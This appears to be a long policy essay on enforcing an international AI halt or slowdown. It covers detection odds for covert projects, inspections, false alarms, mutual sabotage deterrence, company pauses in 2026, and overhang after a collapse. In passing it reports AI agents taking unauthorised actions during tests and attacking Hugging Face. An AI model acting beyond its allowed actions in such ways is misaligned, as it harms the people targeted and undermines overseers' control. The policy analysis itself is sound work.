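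## Deterring violations and responding to them

A low ceiling gives the other parties years to catch a covert project, and a government thinking of starting one will weigh that risk. Suppose the project has probability q of succeeding, success is worth G, and failure costs L. Cheating pays when

qG > (1 − q)L

With a 10 percent chance of success, a covert project is worth attempting only if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. The AI Futures Project puts the chance below 10 percent in its scenario, but changing the assumptions in the model of the race gives very different results. The table counts any project that finishes undetected as a success.

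| Case | Chance of success | Gain needed, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly enforced halt | 4% | 24 |
| Top of the AI Futures Project's estimate | 10% | 9 |
| Careful government under the same halt | 49% | About 1 |
| Weakly enforced halt | 74% | 0.35 |

What a cheater loses if caught depends on what the other parties do. If they only seized the 500,000 H100e in the Plan A scenario, at about $30,000 each, the cheater would lose $15 billion. With a 10 percent chance of success, it would cheat for any gain worth more than $135 billion. That is not much for a lead in a technology that might decide the balance of world power. Threats of further punishment help only if the cheater's leaders believe them. If those leaders see a 50 percent chance that the other parties will do nothing, cheating is worthwhile once the gain exceeds 4.5 times the threatened loss.

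Better detection lowers q and also makes failure worse for the government running the project. If the project runs out of working chips and nobody notices, the government loses only money.

Fear of the technology makes success worth less than G. Suppose a successful project has probability m of losing control of its AI, which would do harm C to the government that built it. Success is then worth (1 − m)G − mC. If C is ten times G, this is negative whenever m is above about 9 percent. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and a government that believed the chance was that high would not want the project even if it were certain to finish. At 1 percent, the risk would reduce the gain by only about a tenth. But the officials most likely to start a covert project are those who worry least about this risk.

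### Would frightened governments cheat?

The commenters who debated dismantling the chip industry disagreed about whether frightened governments would still be tempted to cheat. In a simple model, each side is partly right, because the temptation shrinks as AI becomes more dangerous but never disappears. Suppose AI of capability x is worth 4x to the government that has it and does rx²/2 of harm to each of two countries, where r measures how dangerous AI is. The two governments do best together if each stops at x = 2/r. A government that ignored the harm to the other would continue to x = 4/r and gain an extra 2/r.

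If AI is twice as dangerous, the agreed limit is half as high, and the first small step over it is exactly as tempting as before. But the most a government can gain by cheating also halves, from 2 to 1 if the danger r rises from 1 to 2. A penalty with an expected loss of 1.5 would therefore deter governments that believe r is 2 but not those that believe it is 1. Real penalties tend to grow with the offence. A government that goes slightly over the limit may expect nothing worse than a complaint, so small violations are probably the hardest to deter.

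The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry also expected countries that had blown up their own lithography machines to bomb any covert project they found. That seems plausible, since destroying an expensive industry would be good evidence that a country was willing to make other sacrifices.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it were sure the other had. For example, if a government gets 4 points when both stop, 3 when it races alone, 1 when both race and 0 when it alone stops, it should stop whenever it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to stop. If racing alone were worth 5 points, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Verification might be enough in the first case, but the second also requires punishing violations.

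Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement would probably be unnecessary if leaders understood the danger and acted rationally, because the prospect of conflict might deter them by itself. They contrast this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Relying on leaders' understanding and rationality is demanding, because every government able to hide enough chips would need both, and so would its successors.

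### If slowing a rival is reward enough

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America would reward China even if China's covert project failed. The same kind of calculation can test this objection. Let S be the value to China of slowing America. For China, refusing to sign is worth 0, signing and complying is worth S, and signing and cheating is worth S + qG − (1 − q)L.

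Suppose S is 2, G is 5, L is 1 and the project has a 10 percent chance of success. Signing and cheating is then worth 1.6. That is better than refusing, as the reader's objection implies, but worse than signing honestly, which is worth 2.

The objection is stronger when honest compliance is politically impossible. Leaders might be able to win over their military only by letting it keep a secret project as insurance. They would then have to either cheat or refuse the pause, and in this example they would cheat.

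### How much inspection a rival will accept

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could check each other's data centres, uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. The threat of exposure deters cheating when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The verifier needs more than a 50 percent chance of detection if the loss is twice the expected gain, but only more than 10 percent if it is ten times the gain.

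Governments could make up for weak inspections with harsher penalties, and they may have to, because inspections expose secrets. An inspector with enough access to rule out forbidden training might also learn a model's weights, its military uses or the building's weak points. Two rivals can reach a deal only if each can safely give the other enough access to deter cheating.

The working draft proposes a system meant to reduce the access verifiers need. Network taps would record what the chips did. The operator would keep the records and give the verifier only hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered a record. The verifier could later pick records at random to be examined in a sealed environment, which would release only an answer in an agreed format. The system would also require guards, cameras and wiring inspections, and nobody has yet built the whole thing.

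Random checks are effective against a government that has to hide its violations, because a single failed check exposes it. If the verifier examined a random 1 percent of all jobs, it would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one forbidden job if there were 100 of them, and a 99 percent chance if there were 500.

### From an anomaly to a shared finding

Suppose American analysts notice that a Chinese data centre uses more power than its declared work requires. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would notify China, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council, on which both countries would sit. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar request, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long for AI.

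If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could ask the council for help. The council could have the technical body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions, or it could order a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another party's request. China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

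With a day's notice of an inspection, an operator probably couldn't move thousands of chips past people watching the gates, but could erase a model and its training records. Inspectors might then find the hardware without learning what it had been used for.

The larger weakness is that the council can order an inspection only by consensus. China could block an inspection of its own site, and it would also have to approve the inspectors. A refusal would look suspicious, but even an honest government might refuse because it wanted to protect a military secret. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing that inspections go ahead unless both vote to stop them.

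The council also needs consensus to find that a member has broken the agreement, so the accused government could block that finding too. Both governments would at least see much of the same evidence, because the draft requires the technical body to give them everything it has. But each would also run its own verification effort and might not be able to show the other what its spies had found.

In practice, each government would decide for itself when the evidence was good enough to act on. The draft lets any member take "Protective Actions", including military ones, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto criticism of their own actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks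 its security requires, but they hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling.

### False alarms and convenient malfunctions

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile because a first warning is often wrong. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a government is cheating, and a warning sign appears in 80 percent of cases where a government is cheating and 10 percent of cases where it isn't. After one such sign, the chance that the government is cheating is about 30 percent. A second, independent sign that is equally reliable raises it to 77 percent, and a third to 96 percent.

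How much evidence a government needs before attacking depends on which mistake it fears more. If it thinks missing a real covert project is nine times as bad as attacking an innocent country, it should attack whenever the chance of cheating is above 10 percent. If the first sign of cheating puts that chance at 30 percent, the government would attack and be wrong seven times out of ten. Being willing to attack on such weak evidence discourages cheating, but it also makes honest members less safe. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that governments do go to war over weapons that turn out not to exist.

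False alarms weaken deterrence because a government gains less by staying honest if others may punish it anyway. Deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of punishment if it cheats and the chance if it doesn't. With the figures above, that difference would be 70 percentage points if punishment followed every warning sign. If cheaters could pass off half of their detected violations as malfunctions, it would fall to 30 points.

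Violators could often blame a malfunction. In the verification draft's example, a record fails to match its hash, which could mean that the operator tampered with it, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software made a mistake. The system would screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in a million failed its check by accident, every million jobs screened daily would produce about 365 false alarms a year, but MIRI's draft allows only 20 challenge inspections.

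Verifiers would have to settle most alarms with simpler checks, such as repeating the computation or asking for more records. The verification draft recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn how it usually fails. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures, ending with a judgement of whether the cause was error or malice. The draft does not specify a procedure that both would accept.

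The parties could agree on a maximum number of unexplained faults and treat anything above it as a violation, whatever the cause. Verifiers would no longer have to prove intent, and operators would have a reason to maintain their equipment. But the parties would sometimes punish an operator who was only unlucky, and a cheater could try to stay just below the maximum.

Even without punishment, a false alarm can do serious damage. In the trust dilemma described above, two honest governments could start racing if an alarm reduced either one's confidence in the other below 50 percent.

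### What the other parties can do

If the council found a violation under MIRI's draft, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Except in emergencies, members would try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using sabotage or force. The Security Council could do little against the United States or China, since both can veto its resolutions.

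The table compares the main responses. The entries are rough judgements, and they assume that the violator is a major power.

| Response | Speed | Risk of escalation | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on demand | About a week if the accused government cooperates | Low | Can find it, but does not stop it |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Low to moderate | Mostly punish |
| Cutting chip supply | Immediate for new chips, years for hidden ones | Moderate | Slows it |
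| Sabotage | Weeks or months to prepare | Moderate to high | Delays it |
| Force | Hours or days once attackers know the sites | Very high | Stops work at the sites they hit |
| Releasing others from their limits | Immediate on paper, months in practice | High | Does not stop it, but may overtake it |

Sanctions and chip restrictions put little direct pressure on a covert project that already has its chips, buildings and electricity. Chip failures would reduce its stock only slowly, and China also makes chips of its own. But both measures are reversible, which is an advantage when the evidence might be wrong.

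Scher and colleagues put several conditions on Protective Actions. The acting government would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to change a regime or take territory. In return, the other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack or treat it as aggression.

American or Chinese leaders seem very unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit their own country. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, all involved targets without nuclear weapons. A MIRI researcher answers that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would accept the risk of retaliation and tell other countries to allow monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure. That may be true, but the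 threat has to convince a government that may not share that belief.

Force could also fail to stop the project. Suppose the 500,000 chips are spread evenly over 50 sites and an attack destroys 40 of the sites. By the sixfold rule, research with the remaining 100,000 chips would be about 3.5 times slower, so a project that was four years from success would now need 14. That is a long delay, but the violator would still have copies of its models and a strong reason to hide them better.

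The other parties could instead resume development at full speed. In the model of the race, the leading companies are a year away from a dangerous capability when a halt begins, while the covert project needs 14 years to reach it. If the other parties discovered the project within the first 13 years and could restart immediately, they would reach the capability first. With a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, they would discover it in time in almost 95 percent of cases.

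This would keep the cheater from winning, but it would restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

The threat to resume work would also deter China more than the United States. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. China would then have a lot to lose if American companies resumed work. American leaders would have less to fear from the same threat by China, so China might want some other way to punish an American violation.

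### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not they sign an agreement. A rival that builds a much more powerful AI could lose control of it, putting everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and use it against other countries. Governments would therefore disable a threatening project before it could finish. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Attacks would begin with covert sabotage, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. A government could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

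The nuclear comparison has a weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, based on its own estimate of how close a rival is to a dangerous AI. The government could start a war if it overestimates the rival's progress, or miss its chance to act if it underestimates it.

Other critics doubt that the standoff would be stable, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 reply, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says each side would need to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. It considers the arrangement probably safer than an open arms race, but notes that a country could still build a misaligned AI.

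*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to mutual deterrence, because it would slow both sides down, while a race speeds them up. But the paper warns of military escalation. If better security made sabotage impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Plan A's heavily guarded data centres would make it harder for governments to stop each other's work by sabotage, because the defences that keep thieves away from a model's weights would also keep out saboteurs. At declared sites, governments could solve this by agreeing on a way to shut down the chips, such as locks that disable them unless both sides regularly approve their use. Either government could then stop the other's work without attacking it, though each would have to trust the other not to do so for commercial advantage.

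A covert project would have no such lock, and nobody can sabotage a site they haven't found. MAIM is therefore better suited to an open breakout at declared data centres than to a hidden project. Attackers who found one hidden site would also have to decide whether to strike it or keep watching it in the hope of finding others.

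## When some states and companies comply and others do not

When a government stays outside an agreement, or a company openly keeps training larger models, better inspections don't help because the refusal is already known. The other parties have to change what that government or company wants, or restrict what it can do. Meanwhile, they have to decide whether to keep their own limits.

### If only the cautious slow down

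Voluntary limits appeal most to the developers who worry most about AI. If they slow down and others don't, less cautious developers do a larger share of frontier work. MIRI counts this selection effect among the main dangers of partial adoption. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives it as a reason not to promise safety measures that rivals may not take, since "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

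Suppose three developers, A, B and C, do 100 units of frontier work a year. Each unit has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if A does it, 0.02 percent if B does it and 0.05 percent if C does it.

| Case | A's work | B's work | C's work | C's share | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20% | 2.1% |
| A stops, others carry on as before | 0 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 1.6% |
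| A stops, others take over its work | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 3.2% |

When A stops in this example, C's share doubles, but the total risk falls unless B and C take over more than 31 percent of A's work, perhaps by hiring its staff and winning its customers. B and C might instead slow down if they had been copying A. If they did 20 percent less work, the risk would fall to about 1.3 percent.

The case against pausing alone therefore depends on how much work would move to rivals, which Anthropic does not estimate when it makes this argument. Anthropic also says that a developer who stops can no longer do safety research. The example does not include this loss.

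### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

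Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. At higher levels, it might also need safeguards that no single company could put in place. The policy now includes "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

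Both leading American companies then paused some work anyway. OpenAI paused first, and Anthropic followed after its models took unauthorised actions during tests (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping" (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Each was responding to its own accidents, so these pauses are weak evidence that a company would stop over a danger it had not yet experienced.

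*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Meta nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A signatory can also keep its terms without slowing down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not think the industry needs to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown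 in AI Development* (2026).

The main development since October is another partial pause. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

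Smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of the American lead over China, but by his estimate the delay reduces that lead by less than 2 percent. Anthropic gave up little, so the delay is a weak signal to rivals.

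Rivals cannot easily check whether a company has delayed training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, says that the company's September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that the company could not tell whether other developers were holding back too.

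OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability limits that rise as safety methods improve. *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, published by Diario TI, notes that OpenAI does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators might treat a joint slowdown by rivals as collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked American lawmakers whether such a slowdown would be legal.

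*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require testing, resident evaluators and limits on how quickly companies can use a new model to build the next one. Such a law would cover American companies that refused to volunteer and would avoid the collusion problem, but it would not bind China.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so international agreement is probably necessary. One of Amodei's proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model for AI research. Lifland estimates this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese developers didn't slow down too, the delay could use up most of a six-month lead.

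### Keeping chips from non-parties

MIRI's plan for non-parties begins by restricting their access to hardware. Members would stop exporting AI chips and the machines needed to make them. They would also monitor their own large clusters so that companies in non-parties could not rent chips from data centres in member states. The chips that non-parties already owned would gradually fail or become obsolete.

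People can carry knowledge across borders more easily than chips. MIRI's proposal would therefore prohibit members and their citizens from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting forbidden research anywhere. A researcher who moved abroad to continue the work could be arrested. Members would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make it more expensive for outsiders to hire them.

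Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved purposes. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the cost of monitoring, which is hardest on small countries without large intelligence services. The United States and China would do much of this work early on, which would make joining cheaper for others later.

States that did not join would lose trade. Members could ban AI services developed in those states, partly because companies with no safety rules to follow could undercut those that had them. If a state outside the agreement moved towards superintelligence, members would share intelligence about its work and could use the same sanctions and force against it as against a member that cheated. A member that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters and would still face these measures afterwards.

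The inducements seem weakest for countries with many chips, whose compliance matters most. Access to supervised chips is valuable to a country that has few, but such a country was unlikely to build superintelligence anyway. A country with many chips might want to sell AI more capable than the agreement allows, and the coalition cannot permit that. MIRI relies on the fact that most of these countries depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both.

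MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments treat countries that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Denying chips should work better than denying uranium, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. It still has to work before a country outside the agreement finishes its project.

### Which outsiders could matter

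This plan would need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to join, because their companies control most of the chip supply chain. MIRI says that if these countries and China joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

An agreement could not leave out China in the same way, because China is building its own version of each part of the supply chain, although MIRI says its progress is slow. An agreement without the United States would fail for more obvious reasons.

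Countries outside the agreement matter mainly for the chips they have already bought. A country with 100,000 H100e running at 40 percent utilisation could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so even one with a modest stock could break the limit in MIRI's draft. But by the AI Futures Project's sixfold rule, research on those 100,000 H100e would go about 50 times more slowly than at the leading companies before a deal, so a country working alone would probably fall far short of those companies' progress.

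A country outside the agreement would be more dangerous as a host for members' research than as a developer in its own right. MIRI warns that members could secretly move research to unmonitored countries, and that even a few experienced researchers could make a large difference to a small project. Scher and colleagues expect an American-Chinese halt without global enforcement to gain a couple of years. Denying chips to non-parties would gain more time, though non-parties could still improve algorithms. MIRI thinks they would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage in computing power.

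Criminal groups have a much harder task. One reader of MIRI's proposal worried that drug cartels would hire researchers, and expected the cartels to find plenty of chips that nobody could lawfully use under a ban. MIRI replied that its draft would leave a strong legal market for chips, because owners could keep running existing models under monitoring. Governments would also try to stop smugglers from supplying a cartel.

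At $30,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, which the richest criminal groups might be able to afford. But the sixfold rule implies that their research would be about 300 times slower than at the leading companies. The rule may not hold for so few chips, but it suggests that a criminal group would do better to misuse a stolen or downloaded model than to try to build superintelligence, and a halt on training would not prevent such misuse.

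### A common ceiling helps the follower

Members of an agreement can also have different reasons to resent it. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, the middle of Amodei's range, and have just reached the permitted ceiling. The ceiling then rises at a tenth of the previous pace. If Chinese companies keep working at full speed, they will catch up in ten months, and the American companies will have spent most of that time waiting for the ceiling to rise.

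The two governments could agree on a common speed limit instead. If both sides advanced at a tenth of the previous pace, the nine months of work separating them would take seven and a half years. This would protect the American lead far better than a race would, so Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept it. Even if both governments wanted the same amount of caution, they would still be in dispute over who benefits.

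A follower may therefore welcome a common ceiling, while the leader sees it as giving up an advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead. Whether the leader should accept that loss depends on how much the lead is worth. Suppose each government values winning a race at 10, an enforced tie at 6, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, it prefers the tie only if the race has more than a 14 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The follower, with a 30 percent chance of winning, prefers the tie even if there is no risk of catastrophe.

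A leader less confident of winning would also accept the tie more easily. If its chance of winning were 60 percent, the tie would be at least as good as the race at any level of danger. The American government might therefore be more willing to sign if it believed its lead was shrinking.

The same problem could arise among American companies. Amodei wants his proposed law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but according to UA.News, he leaves regulators to decide which companies those are. Exempting the others would spare small companies a costly burden, but companies further back could catch up before the rules applied to them. The regulator would have to include a fast-moving rival before it passed the companies already covered.

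Domestic enforcement would create other differences. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that federal AI law should set a minimum and let individual states go further in most areas. An American company could then face stricter rules than a Chinese competitor under the same international agreement. If Chinese officials also overlooked missed deadlines, American companies would have a strong argument for relaxing the American rules.

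Military exemptions could be larger than any plausible amount of cheating. In the Plan A scenario, exempting 0.5 percent of the world's 200 million H100-equivalent chips would leave a million outside the rules, twice as many as the covert project hides. An exemption set as a percentage of each country's chips would also favour the country with more chips. Governments could reduce the problem by letting their armed forces run finished models in secret but requiring all training to take place at inspected sites.

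### Making restraint conditional

Negotiators can protect the first countries to sign by delaying the restrictions until enough others have joined. The condition they choose can greatly affect how soon a treaty takes effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, and it took effect in less than two years.

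An AI agreement could combine these approaches by taking effect only after a few named countries essential to the chip supply have joined, along with other countries that together hold, say, 90 percent of the remaining chips. No small country could then block it. The United States and China would each still have a veto, which seems unavoidable, and AI development would continue until the agreement took effect.

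Governments could start sooner with small reciprocal steps. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development first, to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A US pause would be a bigger sacrifice than Anthropic's six-week delay, but it would also be a more convincing signal.

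Shared benefits might help persuade the leading country as well as poorer ones. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time and later a fund to pay their costs, but under a common AI ceiling the richest participant gives up the most. China could offer earlier or more intrusive inspections in return for catching up, which would give the United States something useful without restoring its lead.

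Limits could also loosen if others failed to comply. Tech Trenches says a pledge Anthropic made in June applied only if every rival did the same, which made it "a pledge that never has to be kept". A condition based only on rivals close to the frontier would be harder to use as an excuse. Members could also allow themselves to match a violator's most capable model but not exceed it.

Conditional limits depend on reliable information about other developers. Suppose three members watch one another, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of wrongly concluding that a particular other member is cheating. If any one of these six possible mistakes were enough to loosen the limits, the chance of loosening them by mistake would be about 26 percent a year. Requiring two members to agree would reduce that chance, provided they didn't rely on the same bad evidence.

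Loosening limits to match a violator makes most sense when the main danger is that the violator will use AI to dominate everyone else. If the danger is that nobody can control superintelligence, a second uncontrolled system gives no protection against the first. Loosening limits therefore suits paced scaling better than MIRI's halt. Supporters of the halt would want the other members to stop the violator and keep their own limits.

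## Whether a leaky or short-lived agreement is better than none

An agreement that some members break, and that collapses after a few years, should be judged against the race that would take place without it, not against perfect compliance, which nobody can offer. That judgment should include whatever happens after the agreement ends.

Without an agreement, a government that wants dangerous AI can use all its chips to build it, and may keep the work secret anyway. An agreement that leaves that government with only 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents has slowed it down. The covert project counts against the agreement only if it is more dangerous than the project the government would otherwise have run, perhaps because everyone else has stopped and nobody can match it.

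### What an imperfect agreement can gain and lose

The main gain from a leaky or short-lived agreement is time for safety research. Such an agreement can also reduce the number of developers close to a dangerous capability, even if inspectors miss some chips. Governments would also learn about each other's data centres, which would still be useful after the agreement ended. In *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls Plan A fairly robust to partial or poor implementation. He thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt.

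A short-lived agreement could take away a cautious leader's advantage. Under Plan A, the United States would go from having ten times China's computing power to having less than twice as much, and Chinese companies could read the best American algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, American companies would have less time to work on safety before Chinese companies caught up.

Governments might also become overconfident and neglect their defences after years without discovering a covert project. Work that moves into secrecy loses outside criticism too. OpenAI published a report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026, but the staff of a covert project could not safely tell anyone about a similar accident.

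### The "dry tinder" criticism

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would make a collapse of the agreement especially dangerous. The plan would hold back software from about 2030 while factories kept making chips. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city while building huge flammable structures inside it. By his reading of the AI Futures Project's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and another 100 times as much by 2040. If the agreement broke down, developers could quickly use those chips for forbidden research.

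Davidson assumes that an intelligence explosion goes about five times faster with ten times the computing power. One that would take a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. With the AI Futures Project's figure of six times faster, it would take ten days in 2033 and less than seven hours in 2040.

The figures for 2040 are the least reliable. The growth rates Davidson quotes for later years cover a wide range, so the second increase, estimated at hundredfold, could be anywhere from 20-fold to 300-fold. One reader also objected that some research takes a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, extra chips will not produce it sooner. The ratio may not hold over such a large increase in chips, just as it may not for very small covert projects.

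Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies would publish new methods under Plan A, but the participating governments would forbid the ones they judged too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More companies and countries would acquire the means to do this during the 2030s, and each might defect first for fear that another was about to.

The AI Futures Project's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other government kept sending encrypted permission.

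Davidson doubts that leaders would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a leader who attacks expects retaliation. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres in response to cheating, since China would lose its own in return. Each country could keep its pre-agreement amount of computing power in protected storage, so mutual destruction would leave China with a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half. The two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy.

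Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy. Friedman adds that vulnerable data centres could tempt governments to strike first in a crisis.

### Limiting chips instead

A reader raised the same worry in the LessWrong comments on the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work. The project replied that Plan A relies mainly on chips for progress because algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not. The reader then asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms, and the exchange ends there.

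The reply is good while the agreement lasts, but it doesn't address Davidson's worry that anyone who controls those chips can misuse them afterwards. The choice depends on whether a successful covert project or a general collapse of the agreement is more likely.

The alternative is to stop computing power from growing and let capability rise slowly through better software. Davidson leans towards starting this way, though he is unsure which approach is safer. He accepts that extra chips probably make AI easier to align, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text. Getting the same capability from fewer chips might require models that reason in internal codes people cannot read.

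He favours starting with software because governments could easily allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. But better algorithms are even harder to take back. A reader of Forethought's newsletter added that software progress is less predictable, because someone might discover a method that learns from far less data, and that the two governments would struggle to agree on which research to allow.

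### What remains after a collapse

The table compares what developers would have if each kind of agreement collapsed after five years. It assumes that algorithms normally become three times more efficient each year, and that a halt on research slows this progress to a third of its usual pace. The chip figure for paced scaling comes from the growth rates Davidson quotes.

| Agreement | Chips | Algorithms | Capable developers |
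|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The starting stock, plus any chips made for permitted uses | About 6 times more efficient, mostly through secret or leaked work | Few at first, since research teams have broken up |
| Compute cap | About the starting stock | Up to 240 times more efficient, mostly in use already | Those with large shares of the capped stock, and more as methods improve |
| Paced scaling under Plan A | About 1,000 times the starting stock | Widely published, with the most dangerous methods unused | Many companies in several countries |

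A compute cap leaves the smallest overhang, even though algorithms improve most under it, because developers have already been using the better methods. To go much faster, they would need new chips, which take time to make. But they would still be closer to dangerous AI than when the cap began, and a modest stock of chips might be enough to reach it.

After a halt, companies could restart large training runs as soon as they had reassembled their teams. Under MIRI's draft, the stock of chips might also grow during the halt to serve existing models. If a halt also closed the chip factories, companies would have far fewer chips when they restarted.

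Paced scaling leaves the most unused capacity. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that an algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect in a world that had added chips while holding algorithms back. By the fivefold rule, a thousandfold increase in computing power would shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to about three days.

But speed may not be the main source of danger. One reviewer of Plan A expects the risk to depend more on how much people know about aligning AI when the explosion starts, and that knowledge would have grown during the agreement. The reviewer adds that developers need not go as fast as their chips allow. This is some comfort if the agreement ends slowly, but less if each side thinks the other has already started.

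### How long an agreement might last

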